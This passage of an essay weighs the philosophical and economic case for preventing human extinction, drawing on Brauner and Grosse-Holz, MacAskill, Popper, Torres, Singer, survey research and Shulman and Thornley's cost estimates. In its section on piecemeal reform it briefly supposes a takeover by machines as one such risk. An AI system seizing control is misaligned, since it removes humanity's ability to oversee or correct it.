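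This is the weakest step, because people cause a lot of suffering without wanting it. Farmers keep hens in cages to produce cheap eggs, and slave owners wanted cheap labour. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention factory farming and slavery, and accept that the harm to the victims outweighed the benefit to everyone else. If future people build conscious machines to work for them and don't care how the machines feel, the result will depend on how they feel when nobody tries to make them happy, and we have no experience of that.

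They offer two reasons for hope. The first is that designed minds need not feel pain more intensely than pleasure. Evolution may have given animals this imbalance because a single injury can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal can do it as much good. The second is that "a little concern" for these minds "could go a long way". The record with animals is discouraging on this point, since most people say they care about farm animals' welfare, yet the amount of meat eaten per person has been rising for more than fifty years.

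Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement looks good on most views that add up welfare, but not on an overwhelming majority. They list the balance between deliberate good and accidental harm among the questions they can't answer.

### Changing course later

Defenders often say that survival keeps humanity's options open, so that wiser people can correct our mistakes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more sceptical about this than one might expect. They use some made-up values for settling space, which depend on who controls the future and on what we would value after long reflection:

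| What we would value | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly less suffering | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness as well | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. If people can decide not to settle, good people who had concluded that suffering matters most would stay at home, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The largest loss remains, because indifferent people would go ahead anyway. Ord's long reflection has the same limitation, since the people most likely to hold one already take ethics seriously.

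The fourth step, about who else might settle space, is aimed mainly at pessimists. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −10 and settlement by aliens at −20. If aliens would certainly settle the same region if humanity died out, human survival is an improvement of 10. If there is only an even chance that they would, survival and extinction are equally bad. But this argument works only if she believes aliens would be worse than us, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that we can only guess whether they would be less compassionate. They add that humanity might discover suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it, which is even more speculative.

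The fifth step is better supported. A programme that stops an engineered virus from killing everyone will also stop many viruses that would kill only hundreds of millions of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that such a disaster could lead to war, hasty technological development and worse values, and they roughly estimate that preventing it does half as much long-term good as preventing extinction. A pessimist can accept this and support the programme, but she would do so to make the future better, and might still regret that it made humanity's survival more likely.

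They call efforts to reduce extinction risk "robustly positive" in expectation. That seems too strong, because the result of the first step changes sign when a square root is applied, and the second step relies on a guess about the feelings of machines. But they make it reasonable to think the average is above zero, at least for someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering.

### If suffering counts for more

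Some people think happiness can't outweigh suffering, or can't easily. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views on which preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. The philosopher David Benatar defends an extreme version in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. On his view, an empty planet lacks nothing, and a planet of mostly happy people contains pain that need never have happened. Karl Popper, the critic of utopian blueprints, also denied that happiness and suffering are symmetrical, and wanted public policy to aim at reducing misery.

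On such a view, a good ratio of happiness to suffering is not enough. Suppose humanity fills the Milky Way with 10<sup>36</sup> people and only one in a thousand is miserable. That would still be 10<sup>33</sup> miserable people, compared with the roughly 10<sup>11</sup> people who have lived so far. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the attitude with Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, whose happiness depends on the torment of one child. Some citizens walk away when they learn about the child, and readers who sympathise with them might also reject a mostly happy galaxy.

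The standard objection goes back to 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Popper that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering, and who had a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly, would have a duty to use it. Suffering-focused thinkers can answer that killing people violates their rights even if it reduces total suffering. That is a good reason not to use the weapon, but it doesn't explain why it would be bad if humanity died out painlessly by accident.

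Smart's objection has less force against people who merely give suffering extra weight, and even a moderate weight can change the result. The optimist's average becomes negative if the terrible future counts slightly more than one and a half times as heavily as the excellent one. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) mentions a draft estimate that, given our uncertainty about ethics, suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. With a weight of four, the optimist's average falls from 10.5 to −49.5. To make it positive again by shifting probability from the terrible future to futures worth nothing, she would have to lower the terrible future's chance from 20 per cent to below 8 per cent. With a weight of ten, she would have to lower it to about 3 per cent.

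MacAskill isn't troubled by this because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He may be right, but this repeats the claim that few people want suffering for its own sake, and it has the same problem, which is that suffering can happen even if nobody wants it.

People who hold suffering-focused views don't have to oppose work against extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most such work is roughly neutral even for someone who holds an extreme version of the view with very little doubt, because of its effects on peace and on who else might settle space. Such a person would probably do more good, by her own standards, by trying to prevent the worst futures directly.

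### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's main subject in *Better Futures* is a less dramatic disappointment, in which humanity survives and lives pleasantly but achieves only a small part of what it could have. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), sets out the simple model behind the series:

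value of the future = S × F.

Surviving (S) is the chance that humanity avoids losing nearly all the value of its future this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

MacAskill supposes that S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. Removing all risk to survival would raise S by 0.2, adding 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing that future if humanity survives would raise F by 0.9, adding 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 per cent. Mediocrity therefore accounts for 36 times as much lost value as the risk to survival. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all of that risk.

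The arithmetic is correct, but it depends heavily on F:

| Flourishing (F), with S at 0.8 | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a certain best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The ratio also compares complete solutions to the two problems, and neither solution exists. MacAskill says that the difficulty of making progress on flourishing is the best argument against his proposal, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar importance. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, an online discussion of the essays, he explained that the 20 per cent covers every way of getting stuck with a future of almost no value, not only extinction. He added that the number was an illustration and that his own figure is a little lower.

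He mentions another reason to value survival less. A world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. The futures that a project saves may therefore have a lower F than the futures humanity would have had anyway.

### Why the best future is hard to reach

The comparison depends on F being low, which MacAskill and Moorhouse defend in "No Easy Eutopia". They define a eutopia as a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one. They first note that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and that often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. They suspect that we have similar blind spots, and that the misery of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

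They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, hardly any animal suffering and a restored natural world. Even this could fall far short of the best possible future. Its people might mistreat conscious machines without realising it. They might also pursue pleasure when friendship and knowledge matter more, or pursue friendship and knowledge when pleasure matters more. If more happy people always make the world better, a society that stays near one star also misses nearly all the value it could have created, since some 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

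MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a single flaw can spoil an otherwise good future by supposing that the future's value is the product of several independent scores between 0 and 1, for things such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average future is worth about 0.03. A one-in-a-thousand lucky future is worth about 0.48, so the average future is only about 6 per cent as good.

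Most of this result comes from multiplying the scores. If value were the average of the same five scores, a typical future would be worth 0.5 and an equally lucky one about 0.87, so the typical future would be 57 per cent as good as the lucky one. Severe pain can ruin an otherwise happy life, which favours multiplying. But a world with great art and little scientific curiosity seems to have lost only part of its value, which favours averaging.

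MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible moral theories are hard to satisfy. Satisfying a theory that adds up value without limit requires using nearly all reachable resources in almost exactly the best way. A theory that caps how much value good things can add avoids this demand, but may be hard to satisfy for another reason. If it has no cap on how much value bad things can subtract, or only a similar one, a civilisation spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars could lose half its achievable value because of what happened around one of them.

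They acknowledge that their conclusion is unintuitive, since it implies that we should hope for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction over a guarantee of many futures that would seem wonderful to us. They add that it could still be wrong to choose the gamble on other people's behalf. Most people would probably say that we shouldn't even hope for it, and anyone who is confident that we shouldn't should reject the theories that imply otherwise and expect a higher F.

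Even if few possible futures are good, reaching one need not be hard if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but many aeroplanes exist because engineers looked for those arrangements. MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that future people will agree on the right values and pursue them.

### Concession or answer

The essays effectively answer the charge that the case for reducing existential risk assumes a very good future. MacAskill, who helped to found longtermism, expects humanity to achieve less than a tenth of what it could. In his model, preventing extinction is worthwhile whenever F is above zero, even if it is far below 1.

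Still, MacAskill concedes something to critics who say that longtermists measure everything against an ideal. F does exactly that, and he now considers bringing about a "truly great" future roughly as urgent as surviving. His aims have become more utopian even though his predictions have become less so. He tries to limit this utopianism by refusing to describe the ideal. He says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and should aim for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. This is a more modest goal than a finished utopia, but a society that reflective and tolerant would still be considerably better than any that has existed.

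The fractions can also mislead. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or neutral, since our own world, even without its harm and pain, might score that low. If the best future is vast enough, a tiny fraction of its value could still exceed all the good in history. But the essays mostly set aside futures worse than nothing, so they offer little to change the mind of a pessimist who thinks F is negative.

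### How bad people judge extinction to be

Parfit guessed that most people would see a larger gap between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess and also examined whether a promise of utopia changes people's answers. They asked participants to rank three outcomes:

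- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100 per cent

Schubert and colleagues chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. People who ranked the outcomes, from best to worst, as no catastrophe, 80 per cent killed and everyone killed then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if she chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

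Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and said that humanity "could go on to a long future" if it survived, even after losing most of its population. The utopian version said that surviving humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad:

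| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The American results repeated the British ones, except that the effect of the sterility version narrowly missed statistical significance.

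Parfit was right about most people. The higher figures for zebras suggest that the thought of so many human deaths keeps people from thinking about the species. The last two rows matter most here. Half the British participants found extinction uniquely bad when they were only asked to think about the long term, with no promise that life would be good. About three quarters did when promised a perfect future. So many people find the argument persuasive without a utopia, though the promise of one persuades many more.

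The experiment can't show how good the future has to be. The utopian version described recovery and a long, happy future as certain, whereas the version about long-term consequences described recovery and a long future only as possible. The utopian version also mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture. No version described a long future with the same mixture of good and bad as today, which would have been the best test of whether people need a utopia. The percentages also leave out everyone who didn't give the expected ranking, including a third of the students who saw the original version.

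People devoted to reducing existential risk gave much the same answers with or without the utopian description, and the small difference between their two figures could easily be chance. They may have valued survival whatever the future held, or already had a good future in mind. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, respondents expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. They were also close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better, a premise that most of the large calculations rely on.

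Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, put one of the simpler questions from the 2019 survey to new samples, but did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes or the utopian description. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China said extinction within the next century would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of the Americans in the earlier survey. Between 7 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, and people can accept both without expecting a utopia.

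Americans in one of these studies ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another study, Coleman and colleagues trained some participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes and told them to use it when answering. The training didn't change how highly they ranked preventing extinction, perhaps because it didn't cover how much a future could be worth.

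## Whether the reasoning is a faith or a utopian plan

Some critics say that a small group of people puts preventing extinction ahead of everything else because they have found a substitute for religion. Others see them as utopian planners who would sacrifice living people to a distant ideal. Either charge would embarrass people who claim a scientific attitude. The charges need separate answers because many believers never force their faith on anybody, and many planners have no faith.

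### The likeness to religion

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian in 2015 that the dispute over dangerous artificial intelligence was "really about religion". He thought people were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human, and dramatising their beliefs with a story about the end of days. His remark is about motives and leaves open whether the machines would be dangerous.

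The sociologist James Hughes made the comparison in much more detail in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He writes about millennialism, the expectation that something will destroy the present world and put a perfect one in its place. The best-known version comes from the Book of Revelation, but Hughes finds others in Buddhism, Islam and Marxism. One Buddhist scripture foretells a terrible war, after which people are so sickened that they build a world of billions of happy people who live for thousands of years and marry at 500 on average. The description reads much like Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", except that it includes wishing trees in the public squares.

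Hughes's main modern example is the Singularity, a moment when machine intelligence will supposedly change the world so fast that nobody can predict the result. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. In some versions, people who adopt the new technology early will live long enough to become superhuman, and the rest may be left behind, like the unsaved in the Christian Rapture. Kurzweil jokes about the likeness, but Hughes reports that most people who expect a Singularity angrily insist they are only extrapolating from evidence.

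The case for reducing existential risk fits the pattern less well. In most millennial stories the catastrophe brings about the perfect world, so believers may look forward to it, whereas for Bostrom and Ord a catastrophe would rule out the good future. The closest match among Hughes's types is post-millennialism, the belief that people must bring about the good age by their own efforts. A longtermist comes close to that belief if they are certain that humanity only has to survive a time of perils to enjoy a billion safe years, but not if they give this a 1 per cent chance.

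Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes it a catastrophe if humanity never reaches the posthuman future. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the critical book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this turns reaching that future into an obligation, much as Christian history must end in redemption. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but not of everyone who wants to prevent extinction.

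The philosopher John Gray makes the broadest version of the charge. His *Black Mass* (2007) treats modern politics as a chapter in the history of religion, and the West as unusual in looking for salvation within history. The Hedgehog Review's *John Gray’s Black Mass* (2008) explains that Gray's immediate target was the Iraq policy of George W. Bush and Tony Blair, and that he traces the fault to the Christian idea that history is the story of humanity's redemption. Gray does not conclude that people should give up religion. According to the political philosopher Alan Ryan, in *The Danger of Utopia*, he thinks peace depends partly on public life making room for the non-rational needs that religion satisfies.

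*John Gray, Black Mass* (2011), an admiring blog post, reads Gray as saying that even the liberal belief in gradual reform is a belief in salvation under another name. If so, his charge applies to people who campaign for better schools as well as to people who worry about asteroids, and gives no special reason to distrust the second group. Bill McSweeney, in *Is politics the new religion?*, a review in The Irish Times, objects that Gray confuses a sense of mission with a belief in the end-times. Americans have often thought they were chosen to save the world without expecting it to end. People who work on existential risk may well have a sense of mission too, but they are trying to prevent the end of the world.

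### What a likeness can show

A belief can resemble a religious doctrine, or even begin as one, and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single tiny, dense object. Some physicists disliked the theory because it resembled Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the hot early universe, and nearly all physicists now accept a version of his theory.

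Hughes agrees. He says that fearing a nuclear war differs importantly from fearing a prophesied supernatural event, and that apocalyptic anxiety was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis. He also discusses the millennium bug, a fault in old software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Some Christians saw it as a portent of the end, and some secular people bought guns and emergency generators. Meanwhile, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, and little went wrong on the day. Experts still disagree about how much of that spending was necessary, but the fault was real regardless of how people interpreted it.

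A resemblance to religion can still be a reason to check for bias. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that people who predict they will escape death by merging with machines usually expect this to happen within their own lifetimes. That is suspicious because the evidence about computers doesn't depend on the forecaster's age. The same suspicion hardly applies to Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century, since few people find that consoling. The suspicion applies better to Bostrom's suggestion that some people now alive might survive for billions of subjective years.

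In *Treacherous Utopia*, an interview article in Farsight, Torres describes having felt this kind of consolation. Torres was raised Christian, and losing that faith left a void, which Kurzweil's book filled with a new promise of eternal life in the heavens. Kurzweil's argument seemed more robust to Torres than religion because it relied on trends in technology. We can't infer from one person's history why other people believe something. But someone who knows that she badly wants a conclusion to be true should ask for better evidence before accepting it.

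Hughes suggests watching for four errors:

- the utopian error of expecting things to turn out wonderfully
- the apocalyptic error of expecting them to turn out terribly
- the fatalist error of thinking nothing we do will matter
- the messianic error of thinking that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in saving the world

People who work to reduce existential risk have avoided fatalism, but the messianic error is more tempting for them. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Khatchadourian sensed an electric feeling that a few technical people, working in obscurity and against the consensus, might save the world. Hughes admits that such feelings are sometimes accurate, because particular people occasionally change history.

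These errors can also waste money. Hughes argues that after the September 2001 attacks, apocalyptic fears of bioterrorism helped draw American public health spending away from new infectious diseases such as pandemic flu, which were more likely to cause mass deaths.

### Testing for a scientific attitude

Karl Popper described a better test than likeness to religion. In *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in 1947, he says that a reasonable person thinks "I may be wrong and you may be right" and wants to discuss the matter. She would rather lose an argument than win it by force or propaganda, and she remembers her past mistakes. We can draw three marks of a scientific attitude from this and from Popper's better-known view that scientists should expose their theories to refutation. People with this attitude give reasons that others can examine, say what would count against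 their beliefs, and change their minds when they turn out to be wrong.

The literature on existential risk does well on the first mark. Bostrom published his calculations in enough detail for a stranger to find a ten-billion-fold error in one of them.

It does less well on the second. *Endgame Philosophy* points out that nobody would be left to confirm an existential catastrophe. A prediction of one is also hard to refute. Suppose you think the risk per century is equally likely to be one in six or one in a thousand. If humanity survives the century, your credence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. After ten centuries of survival, it would still be about 14 per cent. So Ord's total is almost untestable within a lifetime, and he can't expect sceptics to treat it as they would a measurement.

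But people can test many of the claims behind such an estimate of total risk. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, and climate scientists can compare their models of nuclear winter with the effects of large fires and eruptions. Lemaître's theory also described an event nobody could observe, and astronomers tested it by checking what it implied about the present sky. Estimates of the risk from machines that don't yet exist are much harder to test in this way.

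There is evidence on both sides about the community's willingness to hear criticism and learn from it. Bostrom and Ćirković chose to publish Hughes's chapter, which compares some of their own community's beliefs to those of doomsday sects. Hughes also gave a talk that year, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. MacAskill has gone further and changed his mind, and now thinks improving the future is about as urgent as surviving.

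On the other side, Torres's essay in Current Affairs, which calls longtermism a secular religion, alleges that people in the movement have intimidated or silenced critics. Torres writes that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a short critique of longtermism. The essay doesn't name the colleagues, so outsiders can't check this account. If it is accurate, those longtermists behaved more like defenders of a creed than like scientists. That would be a good reason to worry about what other critics have kept to themselves, but it wouldn't weaken the arguments for preventing extinction.

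### Popper's argument against blueprints

Popper gave his lecture mainly to explain why well-meaning plans for an ideal society end in violence. He did not think that such plans are always impossible to carry out, and he noted that people had once called some successful reforms impossible. His argument was about how anyone could choose the ideal:

1. An action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to reach some end.
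2. The utopian infers that rational politics must first settle what the ideal society is, and then work towards it.
3. Science can't choose between ultimate ends. Physics can tell someone how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not which of them to build.
4. Utopians with different ideals therefore disagree as rival religions do. When argument fails, each has to win the others over or crush them.
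5. The ideal society takes a long time to build, and people may change their minds about it on the way. To keep everybody working towards the same goal, the planners have to suppress criticism.

Popper rejects the second step. People can judge a policy by how much happiness or misery it brings to everyone it affects, including people alive now, without knowing where history should end up. He recommends "the elimination of concrete evils", such as poverty, disease and war. People agree about these much more easily than about an ideal, because those who suffer from them can describe what it is like.

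He also rejects a kind of calculation familiar to longtermists. "No generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", he says, however much happiness is promised and however many generations would enjoy it. He holds that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. He would therefore not have accepted Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a reason to let living people suffer.

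Popper did care about survival. In the same lecture he warned that the new atomic weapons might destroy civilisation within ten years of the war's end, a figure he changed to twenty when he reprinted the lecture. He saw no reason why an international court and police force couldn't suppress aggression between countries. He objected to building heaven on earth, but he thought people could prevent such disasters by ordinary political means.

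### Torres's and Singer's warnings

Torres applies this worry about utopias to longtermism, arguing that if the future contains nearly infinite value, a true believer could justify almost anything to protect it. Torres thinks the ideology has all the ingredients for a genocide. In the Farsight interview, Torres cites Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which a utopian and apocalyptic movement fought a war that killed over 30 million people by Torres's count. Torres's most recent example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb data centres in countries that defy a ban on dangerous artificial intelligence, even at the risk of nuclear war.

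The philosopher Peter Singer is a more surprising critic, because he is a utilitarian whose writing on poverty helped to inspire effective altruism. In a 2021 column that Common Dreams republished, he accepts that our choices might decide whether life spreads through the galaxy, but warns that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He doesn't accuse any living longtermist of favouring atrocities, but points out that Marx never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorise its people.

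Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Torres in the same Farsight article. He said he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence, and that any ideology can become dangerous. Religions have caused wars, and the search for social justice led to the Gulag, but nobody gives up on justice because of this. Sandberg is right that a critic should look at what people propose to do. But Singer's warning is about what their successors might do, which Sandberg's experience of his colleagues can't settle.

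Longtermists have also complained that Torres quotes people out of context. The Current Affairs essay quotes Bostrom as saying that our first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but his sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he was working out what follows from their theory. The essay also quotes his description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom says we should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

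These omissions make Bostrom sound more callous than he was. Torres has replied that the criticism was aimed at the view Bostrom describes, whether or not Bostrom holds it, and that a field that advises governments can't treat its conclusions as mere thought experiments. That is reasonable, but readers still needed to know that the conclusion depends on a moral theory most people reject. However, Bostrom's complaint about "feel-good projects" in his 2013 article isn't addressed only to utilitarians, so some of what Torres objects to remains even with the context restored.

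### Moral limits and large numbers

Many longtermists say some acts are impermissible even for an enormous expected gain. They also treat their uncertainty about ethics as a reason not to act on one theory alone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is mostly sympathetic to longtermism, devised a case that shows why such limits matter. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. Nobody knows where in Germany he is, and the president must decide whether to destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons.

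The attack would kill Germany's roughly 84 million people. If only the eight billion people now alive count, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the attack is monstrous. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> lives in the distant future equally makes this mass murder look justified, because it then saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times as many as it kills.

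A longtermist can answer that the president has miscalculated. A nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war, and it would almost certainly raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, so it would fail by the president's own standard. But this answer depends on the facts of the case, and in another case a correct calculation might favor the killing. A rule against killing innocent people gives better protection. The rule must be unusually firm, because many people who accept one would make an exception to save a million lives, and longtermists are often talking about far more than a million.

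### Preventing disasters and Popper's reforms

The best reply to the charge of utopian planning is that preventing disasters is what Popper recommended. A programme to detect new viruses fights an evil and needs no blueprint for society, so people who disagree about the ideal society can all support it. Torres ends the Farsight interview by praising "piecemeal change", and compares planning for the very far future to steering along a winding road at night by what lies three miles ahead. But someone who tries to prevent a pandemic this decade is acting on a danger she can already foresee, and the distant future only gives her another reason to prevent it.

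How well the reply works depends on the risk. Pandemics and nuclear attacks have survivors who can describe them, which is what Popper thought made an evil concrete. He also favoured small reforms because people can learn from their mistakes, and people can learn in the same way from pandemics that kill only some of us. Nobody has experienced a takeover by machines, so arguments about it are largely abstract. A comfortable but permanent stagnation is an evil only to someone who already has a grander future in mind, so a campaign against it would resemble the utopian planning Popper opposed.

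Popper's objection to utopian planning also applies to a plan to make humanity safe for ever. Some of the largest estimates assume a million or more safe years. To guarantee them, people would have to keep the same aim for longer than any institution has lasted, and Popper thought planners could keep an aim constant for even a few generations only by suppressing dissent. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, adds that Marx professed to dislike utopianism but still planned his means around an absolute end. MacAskill's refusal to describe the ideal society is therefore not a complete defence against the charge of utopianism.

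The hardest test is a policy that prevents a disaster but costs living people a great deal. Suppose a treaty bans a kind of virus research throughout the world for a century. The ban lowers the risk of extinction over that century by one percentage point, but it also prevents the discovery of medicines that would have saved a million people a year. It therefore costs 100 million lives. If an extinction would kill about eight billion people, the ban saves 80 million of them in expectation:

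| Lives that count | Expected lives saved | Lives lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed in the extinction | 80 million | 100 million | Reject the ban |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as well | about 100 trillion | 100 million | Accept the ban |

The ban doesn't follow a utopian blueprint, and a rule against killing innocent people doesn't obviously forbid it, since it lets people die by preventing research. But the case for it depends on the number of future generations, which Popper said must not decide the matter. If the ban lowered the risk by two percentage points instead, it would save 160 million people in expectation, and he could support it as an ordinary reform. Reducing existential risk therefore resembles piecemeal reform as long as a policy is worth the sacrifice for the people who make it and their near descendants. Beyond that point, a longtermist asks for the sacrifice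 that Popper ruled out, and on some calculations, as Holt complained, the sacrifices need never stop.

Enforcement would bring back the other half of Popper's worry. Governments with many sick citizens would have good reason to break the treaty, and other governments would have to inspect their laboratories or threaten them. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres follows the same logic. The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote about totalitarianism for Bostrom and Ćirković's edited book, feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, which might turn totalitarian. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over this. But longtermists also fear permanent tyranny, so they have their own reason to avoid policies that need so much force.

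Singer advises choosing ways of preventing extinction that also help people now and in the near future. He would presumably reject the ban and fund faster vaccines and better ventilation, which protect people from ordinary flu as well as engineered viruses. A longtermist could support all this spending. She faces a difficulty once the ventilation is in place, when living people would have to pay for the next percentage point of safety and would probably never benefit from it.

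## Reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on the distant future

People alive today should want to pay for a great deal of safety for their own sake, well before longtermists need to ask them to make sacrifices for future generations. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths.

### Putting a price on a small risk

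Economists measure the value of safety by what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower her chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure adds up payments for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would give up her life for $10 million. To estimate it, economists ask people what they would pay, or infer it from the extra wages in dangerous jobs and from spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets.

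The United States has about 330 million people. If a programme lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death would fall by the same amount, and the benefit to Americans would be

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion.

The calculation leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the method to actual policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war to calculate a 17 per cent risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten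 times her chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a programme that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy and research on making artificial intelligence safe. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Their cautious estimate of the benefit runs as follows:

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
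2. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. This saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

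About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think the effect is better guessed at 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

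The programme's value depends almost entirely on how much it would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but they have not measured it. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, it would return about $65 billion on $400 billion.

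The evidence for the pandemic measures is firmer because it does not depend on estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect these measures to cost.

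### Asteroids, with and without future people

The American judge Richard Posner had made a similar case in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, that Posner divided yearly spending on avoiding a disaster by what the disaster would cost. This gives the yearly probability at which the spending would make sense. If the real probability is much higher, people are probably spending too little.

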